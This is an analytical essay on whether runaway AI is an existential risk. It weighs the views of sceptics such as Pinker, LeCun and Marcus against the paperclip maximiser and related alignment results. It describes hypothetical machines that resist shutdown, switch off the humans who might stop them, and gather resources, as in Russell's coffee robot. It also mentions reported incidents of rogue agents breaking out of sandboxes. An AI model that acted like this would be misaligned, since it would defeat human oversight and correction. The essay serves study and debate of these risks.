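# Runaway AI as an existential risk: why some commentators dismiss it, and the paperclip maximiser as a reply

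## What is feared and what the sceptics deny

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The loss must be permanent, so a pandemic that killed one person in ten would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

Some of the best-known researchers in the field take the possibility seriously. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They are the three most cited living AI scientists, according to *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. Other scientists and commentators think the fear rests on a confusion, the odds are tiny, engineers would fix problems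 as they arose, or the subject wastes attention.

### The terms

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including chemistry, programming, military planning and persuasion. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because it outperforms humans only at arithmetic.

Runaway AI is an AI system whose actions people can no longer stop or correct. A lorry can run away downhill when its brakes fail, even though it is not intelligent and has not modified its own engine. Similarly, an AI system could escape human control without first improving itself, though many of the feared scenarios include self-improvement.

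An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on an objective, which is the quantity or condition it uses to rank outcomes. A car's navigation device is a simple optimiser that compares routes and picks the fastest. If that route passes a primary school at closing time, the device still recommends it, because its objective covers travel time but not the children's safety. An objective that leaves out or misstates something the system's designers care about is called misspecified.

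A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only as a means. If someone saves up for a train ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal, and the ticket and the money are instrumental goals. If she had wanted to hear a concert in the same city instead, she would have needed the same ticket and money.

### Malice and collateral damage

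A runaway system might destroy humanity in two ways. It might aim to destroy us, as the machines do in the *Terminator* films. Or it might aim at something else and destroy us as collateral damage, as a builder who drains a pond kills the fish without having anything against them.

Most people who warn about AI fear collateral damage. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, an explainer from September 2026, emphasises this and adds a separate worry about misuse, in which a murderous person gets an AI system to design a virus. Most of the argument about runaway systems does not apply to that case, because the ill will is human and the machine does as its user asks. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50 percent, but even he does not predict hostility. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe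 Out Humanity Within 10 Years*, he fears that a very capable system would treat people as obstacles if they tried to limit its resources, change its goals or shut it down.

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and one of the most prominent sceptics, argued against the two routes in turn, starting with malice, in a 2018 Popular Science essay, *We're told to fear robots*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his view, humans combine intelligence with a taste for dominance because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive, but a system that engineers design need not have that taste.

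Pinker then discussed collateral damage under the name "Value Alignment Problem". His examples include a system that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, and the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that turns everything, including people, into paper clips. He called these stories "self-refuting" because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but cannot work out what its instructions meant.

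Pinker's first argument does not rule out the second route, because a machine with no desire to dominate can still flood the town. The people he criticises also separate intelligence from goals, and they infer that a very clever machine need not have decent goals. His case against collateral damage therefore depends almost entirely on his charge that the scenario is self-refuting, and on his further claims that intelligence is not a single all-purpose power and that a machine can do little without human cooperation.

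### The worried argument in five premises

Writers on the worried side set out their case in different ways. MIRI goes from the claim that AI will not stop at human level, through goal-directed behaviour and wrong goals, to a lethal result. It helps to cut the argument a little differently, so that each premise can face its own critics:

1. People may build machines far more capable than themselves, and those machines may gain great power.
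2. High intelligence does not guarantee humane goals.
3. A misspecified objective, pursued hard enough, ruins what it omits.
4. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running and to gather resources.
5. People may fail to stop the system in time.

The navigation device shows how these premises fit together without the machine hating anyone. It does little harm at present because it only makes suggestions, and a driver who sees the school can take another road. Suppose it could also close roads, change traffic lights and buy land for a bypass (premise 1). Greater skill at these tasks would not make it care about children (premise 2). The harder it worked to cut journey times, the more it would sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out, including crossings, speed limits and perhaps the school itself (premise 3). It could not cut journey times while switched off, and it could cut them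 further with a bigger budget, so staying on and getting money would both serve its objective (premise 4). If the town's engineers noticed too late, or could not find a switch that still worked, the damage would go uncorrected (premise 5).

The five premises imply only that a catastrophe could happen, because premises 1 and 5 use the word "may". Someone could accept all five and still think a catastrophe improbable. MIRI makes a much stronger claim, that with anything like current methods "the expected outcome is human extinction". To support that claim, the premises would need "probably" in place of "may", and the misspecification would have to be of a kind that people would not survive.

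The list also rests on the assumption that the system behaves like an optimiser. A program that answers a question and then stops has little use for a bigger budget. MIRI argues for goal-directed behaviour as a separate step. Anyone who doubts that systems will behave this way disputes premises 3 and 4, at least as they apply to the machines that companies will build.

### Four kinds of dismissal

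The boldest dismissal is that a runaway AI catastrophe cannot happen. Pinker came close to this in a 2018 Popular Science essay, where he called the concept of artificial general intelligence "barely coherent" and the collateral-damage scenarios self-refuting. He acknowledged that nobody can promise a future without cataclysm, but ruled out this particular scenario on conceptual grounds. If he is right, there is no need to estimate its odds. However, a machine of the supposedly incoherent kind would refute his claim.

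Others think it is very unlikely. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, takes this view, at least for the near term. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but he does not believe that machines are trying to take over, now or soon. Even if they were, he says, someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence would lead to human extinction, and he has never seen anyone do that well. His headline claim concerns 2030, so a reader could accept it and still worry about 2060.

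In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz tentatively sides with a group of experts and practised forecasters who put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century at 0.38 percent. She thinks all such numbers are guesses, however.

A rough calculation shows how estimates can differ so widely. Suppose the argument has five steps, each equally probable if the earlier ones hold. At one in three per step, the probability that all five hold is about 0.4 percent, close to the figure Véliz prefers. At 87 percent per step, it is about 50 percent, which is where Soares starts. Neither of them reached their figure this way, the two figures cover different periods, and some of the premises are general claims rather than events. Still, reasonable people often differ by as much as one in three and 87 percent on a hard question,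 and over five steps that difference grows to a factor of more than a hundred.

A third group says that we would prevent it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told Fortune that he is not worried "at all" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called the year's incidents with rogue AI agents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test their systems. He is denying premise 5. LeCun may well be right about the cause, but the fact that preventable incidents happened anyway makes it harder to argue that people will prevent the next one. He also said that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which people worried about extinction could cite in support of their own view.

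The last dismissal is that runaway AI deserves no attention now. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) attribute this view to the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng. By their account, he considers the future "so uncertain" that nobody can usefully address concerns about advanced AI, and he would put immediate, better-defined problems first. They write as critics, since their survey sorts sceptical arguments by the type of mistake each supposedly involves. Someone can hold this view without estimating the danger, because it rests only on a judgment about where effort is useful.

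A person may hold one of these views without the others. Marcus expects superintelligence, so he does not think it impossible. LeCun talks about prevention, so he accepts that there is something to prevent. Ng's reported view is compatible with a serious danger later on. Some people combine the views. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and also argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic measures. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they add that governments should not act on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction. The distinction also matters when replying to sceptics, because evidence that AI systems keep getting more capable counts against "it cannot happen" but has little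 bearing on "we would prevent it".

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He had spent about three years, mostly at its rival OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In a thread on X, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.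 Both men also said that current models pose no threat of extinction, so the argument that followed was about future systems.

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. In Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics writer Noah Smith says he does not know why this one spread so much further, but guesses that a recent AI breakthrough in mathematics and the July break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face contributed. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him.

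Much of the early reaction concerned motives. David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that hardly anyone considered that the warnings might be sincere but wrong. Marcus argued similarly that Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed but had no special knowledge of how the wider world works. That seems right. The thread and Hubinger's reply are good evidence that some people inside these companies are afraid, but much weaker evidence that their fear is justified.

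The most sustained exchange was between Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined the debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and explained his doubts there. According to a Chinese summary of the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, he still held that the paperclip scenario confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. He also conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of models has been more capable than the last and that nobody has a compelling reason to place the limit just below human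 level.

The dispute was still going on in November. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reported that Coxon had told an interviewer at Stanford he was not sure he had been right to leave. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to protesters outside its headquarters. He said in AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) that AI risk was now a political problem and no longer a technical one. Four days later, Pinker (2026) published a second long essay on the dispute, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, has Pinker dismissing Alexander's odds of 25 to 30 percent as "moods with decimal points". According to its scorecard, the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, which leaves them disagreeing mainly about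 what kind of thing AI is.

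## The paperclip maximiser and what it is meant to show

The paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, is the best-known reply to people who think that only a malicious machine could be dangerous. Many readers know a version like the one in O'Connell's *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), in which a stationery company tells a machine to maximise production and the machine turns all available matter, including living things, into paperclips or the means of making them. The original is shorter and differs slightly, in ways that affect what the story can prove.

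### Bostrom's scenario

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned paperclips twice, to make two separate points.

The earlier passage comes from a list of ways in which a superintelligence would differ from other technology, one of which is that it need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom finds it plausible that a machine could have serving humanity as its top goal and no desire to rebel. He thinks it just as possible that a machine would have an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change it. Paperclips stand for any goal at all, and the goal in this passage is not the result of anyone's mistake. Bostrom's point is that a highly intelligent machine need not have a sensible goal. He later called this the orthogonality thesis.

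He returns to paperclips when he discusses how things could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the resulting machine might turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He does not say what the mistake would be, and nobody in the paper asks for paperclips. In a subtler version, the machine creates a world that looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

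The two points are separate, and an objection to one may not affect the other. If Pinker is right that competent engineers would never make so crude a mistake, that answers the passage about programmers, but a very intelligent machine could still have a worthless goal. The possibility of worthless goals also doesn't imply that anyone will build a machine with one, since serving humanity is a possible goal too.

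IFLScience's *How An AI Asked To Produce Paperclips Could End Up Wiping Out* quotes a fuller version that Bostrom gave HuffPost in 2014. The machine would do better without humans because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. Human bodies also contain atoms that it could make into paperclips. Both reasons are instrumental, so a machine that collected stamps would have similar ones.

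A person can accept the thought experiment and still want superintelligence to be built, as Bostrom did. His 2003 paper ends by recommending one "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help people survive other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. He still leaned that way in a 2026 interview, reported in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. He called himself a "fretful optimist" and argued that people alive today would probably gain life expectancy from advanced AI even if it is quite risky.

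### Older stories with the same shape

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because his food turned to gold too. He got exactly what he asked for, but his request left out part of what he wanted. The sorcerer's apprentice, by contrast, nearly drowned because he made a broom carry water and did not know the spell to stop it.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), put the two problems together in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring rules did not match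 what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener thought that speed alone could cause this problem, without superintelligence, because a machine no cleverer than its operators could finish its task before they understood what it was doing. He advised that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

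The bottle factory closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, and its product is just as trivial. It does limited damage because it has to buy its glass and electricity and eventually runs out of money. Bostrom's machine has the same kind of objective but can take what it needs. It therefore causes extinction rather than bankruptcy because it is powerful and people fail to stop it, which are premises 1 and 5 of the worried argument. Someone who doubts those premises can agree with Wiener about objectives without fearing extinction.

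Another forerunner concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. People ask an AI to prove the conjecture, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone in the process. AI Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The story makes the paperclip maximiser look less like a special case, because the AI is asked for a single proof rather than as many as possible. It still has a use for unlimited matter, since more computing power improves its chance of finding the proof.

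Pinker places the sorcerer's apprentice with Pandora, Frankenstein and the Y2K bug in a long line of technological scares that always find an audience. He is right that a story's popularity is no evidence that it will come true. But Wiener used the tale to illustrate a claim about incomplete instructions and late intervention, and people can test that claim regardless of the tale's age.

### Yudkowsky's version

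Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, also wrote about a paperclip machine on a mailing list in 2003, but he now draws a different lesson from it. According to the entry at the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, he says the humans in the story were supposed to have given the AI some goal other than making paperclips, and its internal processes converged on one that looks completely arbitrary to them. The entry now calls the machine a "squiggle maximiser", after the tiny molecular shapes it makes in place of paperclips.

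Researchers call a wrongly stated objective a failure of outer alignment. If the objective is right but training produces a system that pursues something else, they call it a failure of inner alignment. For example, suppose a company trains a system to run a restaurant and rewards it whenever customers leave satisfied. Throughout training, satisfied customers leave empty plates. The trained system might pursue empty plates instead of satisfied customers, and nobody would notice as long as it had to feed people to get them. If it later gained the power to empty plates in some other way, it would no longer have a reason to feed customers.

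This version answers the objection that people should simply not ask for paperclips, because even a perfect objective would not be enough if training did not instil it. However, it requires more assumptions than Bostrom's version, in which the programmers only have to make a mistake. Training has to produce a system with a goal of its own, that goal has to differ from the intended one, and it has to survive further training.

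It is unclear how much of this Yudkowsky had in mind in 2003. According to the entry's revision history on LessWrong, a discussion site he founded, an editor first described the inner-alignment lesson as the original intention and later changed this to what Yudkowsky "has since stated". His original intention matters little to the argument, because both versions end with a powerful machine whose objective omits almost everything people care about.

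### Why the omitted things go to an extreme

A small example shows why an incomplete objective can do much more harm than a sceptic might expect. The sceptic might grant that a machine's objective includes paperclips and leaves out people, but still expect people to end up with only somewhat less than they would like.

Suppose a town has 100 units of some resource. It can use them for clips (c) or for human needs (h), or leave them idle. The true value to the townspeople is ln c + 4 ln h, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a logarithm, each extra unit adds less value than the one before. The logarithm also falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero, so no number of clips can make up for having nothing for human needs. The 4 means that a given percentage change in h matters four times as much as the same percentage change in c.

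The machine's only objective is c. At the start, 5 units go to clips, 80 go to human needs, and 15 are idle. Suppose the machine takes the idle units first.

| Clips (c), which is also the machine's score | Human needs (h) | Idle | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 15 | 19.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 20.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 18.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 13.7 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 4.6 |

The machine does some good at first by putting the idle units to work, until it reaches 20 clips and 80 units for human needs, the best possible division. After that, each extra clip does harm. Once clips take up more than about 56 units, the town is worse off than before it switched the machine on. As h approaches zero, the true value falls without limit.

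At the best division, moving one unit from human needs to clips means the town gains about 0.05 and loses about 0.05. At 60 clips, the town loses six times what it gains from the same move, and at 90 clips it loses 36 times as much as it gains. But the machine's score goes up by exactly one each time. Human needs have no weight in its objective, so it would keep moving units to clips however much the town lost. This is why an optimiser pushes what its objective omits to an extreme, even without any hostility towards the townspeople.

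The example also shows why good early results are weak evidence of a good objective. Someone who watched the machine only until it reached 20 clips would see its score and the town's welfare rise together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. In their model, the world has several attributes that people value, and a robot's objective mentions only some of them. They make four main assumptions:

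- People always prefer more of each attribute, other things being equal.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so a little less of one makes room for a little more of another.
- The robot keeps improving its score until it reaches the highest possible level, or, where there is no highest level, keeps raising it without limit.
- The objective stays fixed, and nobody intervenes.

They first show that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve its score, so the state would not be final.

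The lowest possible level of an omitted attribute might be tolerable, so the main theorem needs two more conditions. The first is that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of value, the set of feasible states with at least that value is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the true value below any given level.

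The town example illustrates the second condition. If 50 units were always reserved for human needs, the machine would stop at 50 clips and the true value would be 19.6, which is below the best possible result but above the starting point. The conclusion would therefore not follow if the things people care about had a guaranteed minimum, even with a bad objective.

The theorem shows that an incomplete objective is not harmless in itself, but it does not establish how long the decline takes or whether anyone dies. It also assumes that the robot optimises without limit and that nobody stops it, which many sceptics deny.

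### The obvious repairs

The natural response is to add human needs to the objective, which works in the town because there are only two things to list. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but the objective can include only two of these. Whichever two the designers choose, optimisation eventually leaves them worse off than when they started.

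Giving the machine a goal that stands in for human welfare does not solve the problem either. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* repeats Yudkowsky's example of a machine that maximises smiles as a measure of happiness and fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that such gaps are fundamental and do not just come from poor engineering. Economists and lawyers have long known that no contract covers every situation. Suppose a baker agrees to bake as many loaves as possible, under a contract that does not mention flour. He will not steal his neighbour's flour, because he knows that his community regards theft as wrong. On their account, an AI system would also need some way to use community norms to fill in what its instructions leave out.

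Perhaps a machine could learn a much fuller objective from huge amounts of data. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied how much information it would need. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes, and define a catastrophe as a result below some safety threshold. That threshold is no higher than what people could expect from an AI that acts without any knowledge of the world. They prove that the information required is at least A/p, where A measures how hard it is to pick out an acceptable outcome and p is the greatest chance that any particular outcome turns out to be achievable. If p is tiny, the designer has to supply a long list of acceptable outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unachievable.

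They illustrate this with an AI system that maintains a company's software. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes, which would be infeasible. But the result depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale that goes up to 1, optimising an arbitrary objective scores about 0.01, and p is one in a billion. The formula then gives a minimum of about 290 megabytes. The real requirement could be much higher, since this is only a lower bound, but the theorem would not prove that it is.

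The theorem also assumes that a machine that learns the value of one outcome can infer nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the machine generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but still not between groups. Real preferences are more regular than that. Someone who knows that people hate floods can guess that they also hate fires. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt that a short objective would be safe, but a weaker reason to doubt that a machine could learn a safe one.

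Bostrom pointed out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even a machine asked for only a million paperclips would have reason to keep working after making them, because it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded. Some of the paperclips might be faulty, or it might have miscounted. If the goal is at least a million, making more guards against these errors. If the goal is exactly a million, the machine can still inspect and recount them for ever, and build better instruments and computers to help it do so.

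Suppose the machine is 99.999 percent sure that it has succeeded, and another count would raise that to 99.9999 percent. The gain is tiny, but if the objective contains nothing else, the machine has no reason to stop counting. A small penalty for each unit of electricity used would end the recounting once the penalty exceeded the gain. But the machine would still have no reason to avoid a method that used little electricity and did great damage in some other way.

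A satisficer is an agent that accepts any result above a threshold instead of looking for the best one. It would not need to be certain to the last fraction of a percent, so it would avoid the endless recounting. In the town, a machine that accepted 20 clips as enough would stop at the best possible division.

The problem with a threshold is that it sets how much to achieve but not how. Suppose the town sets the threshold at 50 clips. If the machine uses the idle units first, the true value ends at 19.6, which is better than at the start. If it leaves them idle and takes everything from human needs, the true value ends at 18.1, which is worse. The machine's score is 50 in both cases. Bostrom made a similar point in his 2014 book. The drastic plan that a maximiser would choose is also good enough for a satisficer, which might adopt that plan if it happened to think of it first.

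This objection shows that satisficing does not guarantee good behaviour, but not that a satisficer would usually behave badly. Most ways of getting a million paperclips are ordinary, and buying them is probably the easiest. Marklund and colleagues give some support to limited optimisation. In their model, an AI that can stray only a little from uninformed behaviour can do better than one that knows nothing, even with a very crude objective. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires that some uninformed policies are better than others, and it shows only that a suitable objective and limit exist. The designer still has to find them, and a tighter limit makes the AI less useful.

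The designers could tell the machine to leave everything outside its objective as it was. If the town's machine had to keep human needs at 80, it could use only the idle units and would stop at the best division. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine leaves unchanged every attribute its objective omits, and the objective values the listed ones as people do, any gain on the objective is a real gain. But the designers would have to protect many things they have not managed to list. Some researchers would therefore penalise any large departure from how the world would have been without the machine. A cure for cancer would also be a large departure, however, so a penalty strong enough to prevent disasters might also prevent much of the good.

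Finally, people could check on the robot regularly and correct its objective before the damage builds up. The townspeople could let it use the idle units and then tell it to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can produce steady improvement, even though every objective is incomplete. This requires that the robot not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or get in the way when they change its objective. Without the rule against waste, the only plan certain to avoid a loss is to switch the robot off at once.

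This seems the most promising of the repairs, and it is how companies already develop software. It also moves the disagreement to premise 5, where the arithmetic cannot settle it. LeCun expects people to catch problems and fix them, while Bostrom's machine resists having its goal changed.

### What a thought experiment can prove

The paperclip maximiser is a counterexample to the common argument that if the designers mean well and the goal is harmless, the result will be harmless too. It describes a coherent case in which the designers mean well, the goal sounds harmless and everyone dies. One such case is enough to show that the argument needs another premise, such as that the objective covers everything important or that people could stop the machine in time.

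The example works even though nobody would build a paperclip maximiser. According to LessWrong, paperclips are a good choice because such a machine is so unlikely and because nobody has strong feelings about paperclips. If the story were about curing cancer, the value of the goal might distract readers.

A counterexample does not show how likely an outcome is. A story about a man killed by a falling piano shows that pavements are not perfectly safe, but it is no basis for estimating how many people die that way. Likewise, the paperclip maximiser does not show what proportion of future AI systems would resemble it. MIRI's claim that extinction is the expected outcome needs evidence about how companies will train their systems, what goals those systems will have and how much power they will get. Vivid stories can also mislead people about probability, because each added detail makes a scenario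 easier to imagine but less likely.

In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), the computer scientist and writer Erik J. Larson makes a broader objection. He argues that thought experiments like Bostrom's reveal less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears. He also discusses one by Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine so large that a visitor could walk around inside it. The visitor would see parts pushing against other parts, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that mechanism cannot account for the mind. A materialist can imagine the same visit and conclude only that perception is hard to recognise from the inside, so people seem to draw whatever conclusion fits the intuition they started with.

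Readers may find the paperclip maximiser chilling or absurd, depending on whether they already distrust machines. O'Connell, who spent months interviewing people worried about AI, did not believe the scenario but found it fascinating as a guide to the "rationalist mindset" of Silicon Valley.

The best reply is that part of the argument does not depend on intuition. Larson also mentions Isaac Newton, who saw an apple fall and wondered whether the same force held the Moon in its orbit. That thought experiment led to calculations that anyone could check. The argument about objectives has partly done the same. Optimists and pessimists will calculate the same true value for the town at 90 clips, 13.7, and they can check the same proof of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Bostrom also introduced the example to warn against a common intuition. Readers tend to assume that a brilliant machine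 would find paperclips pointless because a brilliant person would, and he thought that picturing machines as people led to many mistakes.

Larson's objection is stronger against applying the argument to real AI systems. The calculations are about optimisers, and showing that real systems are optimisers of the relevant kind takes further evidence. Brown reports a technical reason for doubt in *Screaming in a windowless van*. The scenario fits reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. By his account, that method has fully succeeded only in narrow settings such as board games and simple video games, because the real world is too large and varied. Today's chatbots are based on language models, which work differently.

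This is a reasonable caution about the machine in the story, which pursues its goal perfectly and without limit. But the contrast with language models is less sharp than it sounds. As Marklund and colleagues describe, after initial training developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning, using a reward estimated from people's choices between answers. Developers also often keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, which limits how hard it optimises. This gives some protection against an incomplete objective, but the protection weakens if developers loosen the limit to get more capable systems.

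## Why would a machine want to harm anyone?

A machine could be powerful enough to destroy humanity and still have no reason to do so. Pinker's argument against malice, which LeCun shares, has three premises:

1. Human desires to dominate come from natural selection.
2. Engineers design AI systems, so those systems have not inherited such desires.
3. Intelligence does not supply goals.

### The argument from evolution

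Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, admits that history has produced the occasional megalomaniac, but blames testosterone-sensitive circuits in the human brain. In his view, people who fear a machine takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He finds it telling that few of them imagine a machine that develops along female lines and can solve problems but has no desire to dominate anyone.

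In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador consider whether intelligent animals seek dominance. Elephants and orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans do not seek dominance. The males of both species do fight over access to females. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, which helps an animal survive, as horns do, but does not create a wish to rule.

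Orangutans are decent evidence that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance. But a female orangutan with no interest in ruling others still looks for food and runs from danger. The argument for worrying about runaway AI only requires a machine that protects itself and gathers resources, whether or not it enjoys power. Zador and LeCun reply that the survival instinct is also a product of natural selection, so an AI system need not have it either. Their case therefore depends on evolution being the only likely source of self-protection.

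The second premise is true, but companies design modern AI systems only in a loose sense. Developers choose a measure of success, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on it. This differs from natural selection, because the developers pick the measure and the systems do not compete to reproduce. But the developers do not write the resulting behaviour directly. If staying in operation helped a system score well, training could also reinforce behaviour that keeps it in operation.

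Few people who worry about runaway AI dispute the third premise, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker illustrated the premise in his Popular Science essay with the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

The evolutionary argument therefore shows that intelligence alone does not give a machine hostile final goals. Pinker goes further in his 2015 essay. He asks whether an AI system would deliberately disable its safeguards, and replies, "Why would it want to?" A machine with no hostile final goals might still do so as a means to some other goal, and the argument does not rule this out.

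### Instrumental convergence

The usual answer is that a machine might disable its safeguards because they were in the way. In a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve their own abilities and acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it, which need not involve feeling or instinct. Most people, for example, fill in tax returns every year because of what would happen if they didn't, rather than from instinct.

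Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that certain things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

A well-known illustration comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. He imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Nobody has programmed it to value its own existence, but as Russell told Vanity Fair, "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". It therefore has a reason to keep running, at least until it delivers the coffee, and to stop anyone who tries to switch it off on the way.

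A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself only because it can't fetch the coffee if it stops working. Evolution gave animals a fear of death that doesn't depend on their other goals, and Zador and LeCun are right that a machine need not have one. But a goal that takes time to achieve can produce some of the same behaviour.

### What LeCun and Russell disagreed about

LeCun posted his article with Zador on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and others challenged it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a simple mathematical model in which his coffee robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the chance that the human interferes, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing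 the button. Russell emphasised that the robot needs no hatred, emotions or survival instinct to do this.

One of LeCun's replies was that the robot's interest in self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is a fair point about errands, and many useful tasks are errands. It is less reassuring about jobs that never finish, such as managing investments, and even on an errand the robot could harm someone who gets in its way before it finishes.

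LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, also said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or to leave themselves no way of adding safeguards later. He compared this to building cars without brakes. Russell answered that companies already deploy systems with the wrong objectives, such as social media algorithms that maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of noticing a side effect and correcting it.

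They were both right about Facebook, which chose a poor objective and was later able to change it. The example is reassuring only if people would also have enough time and access to correct a more capable system's objective.

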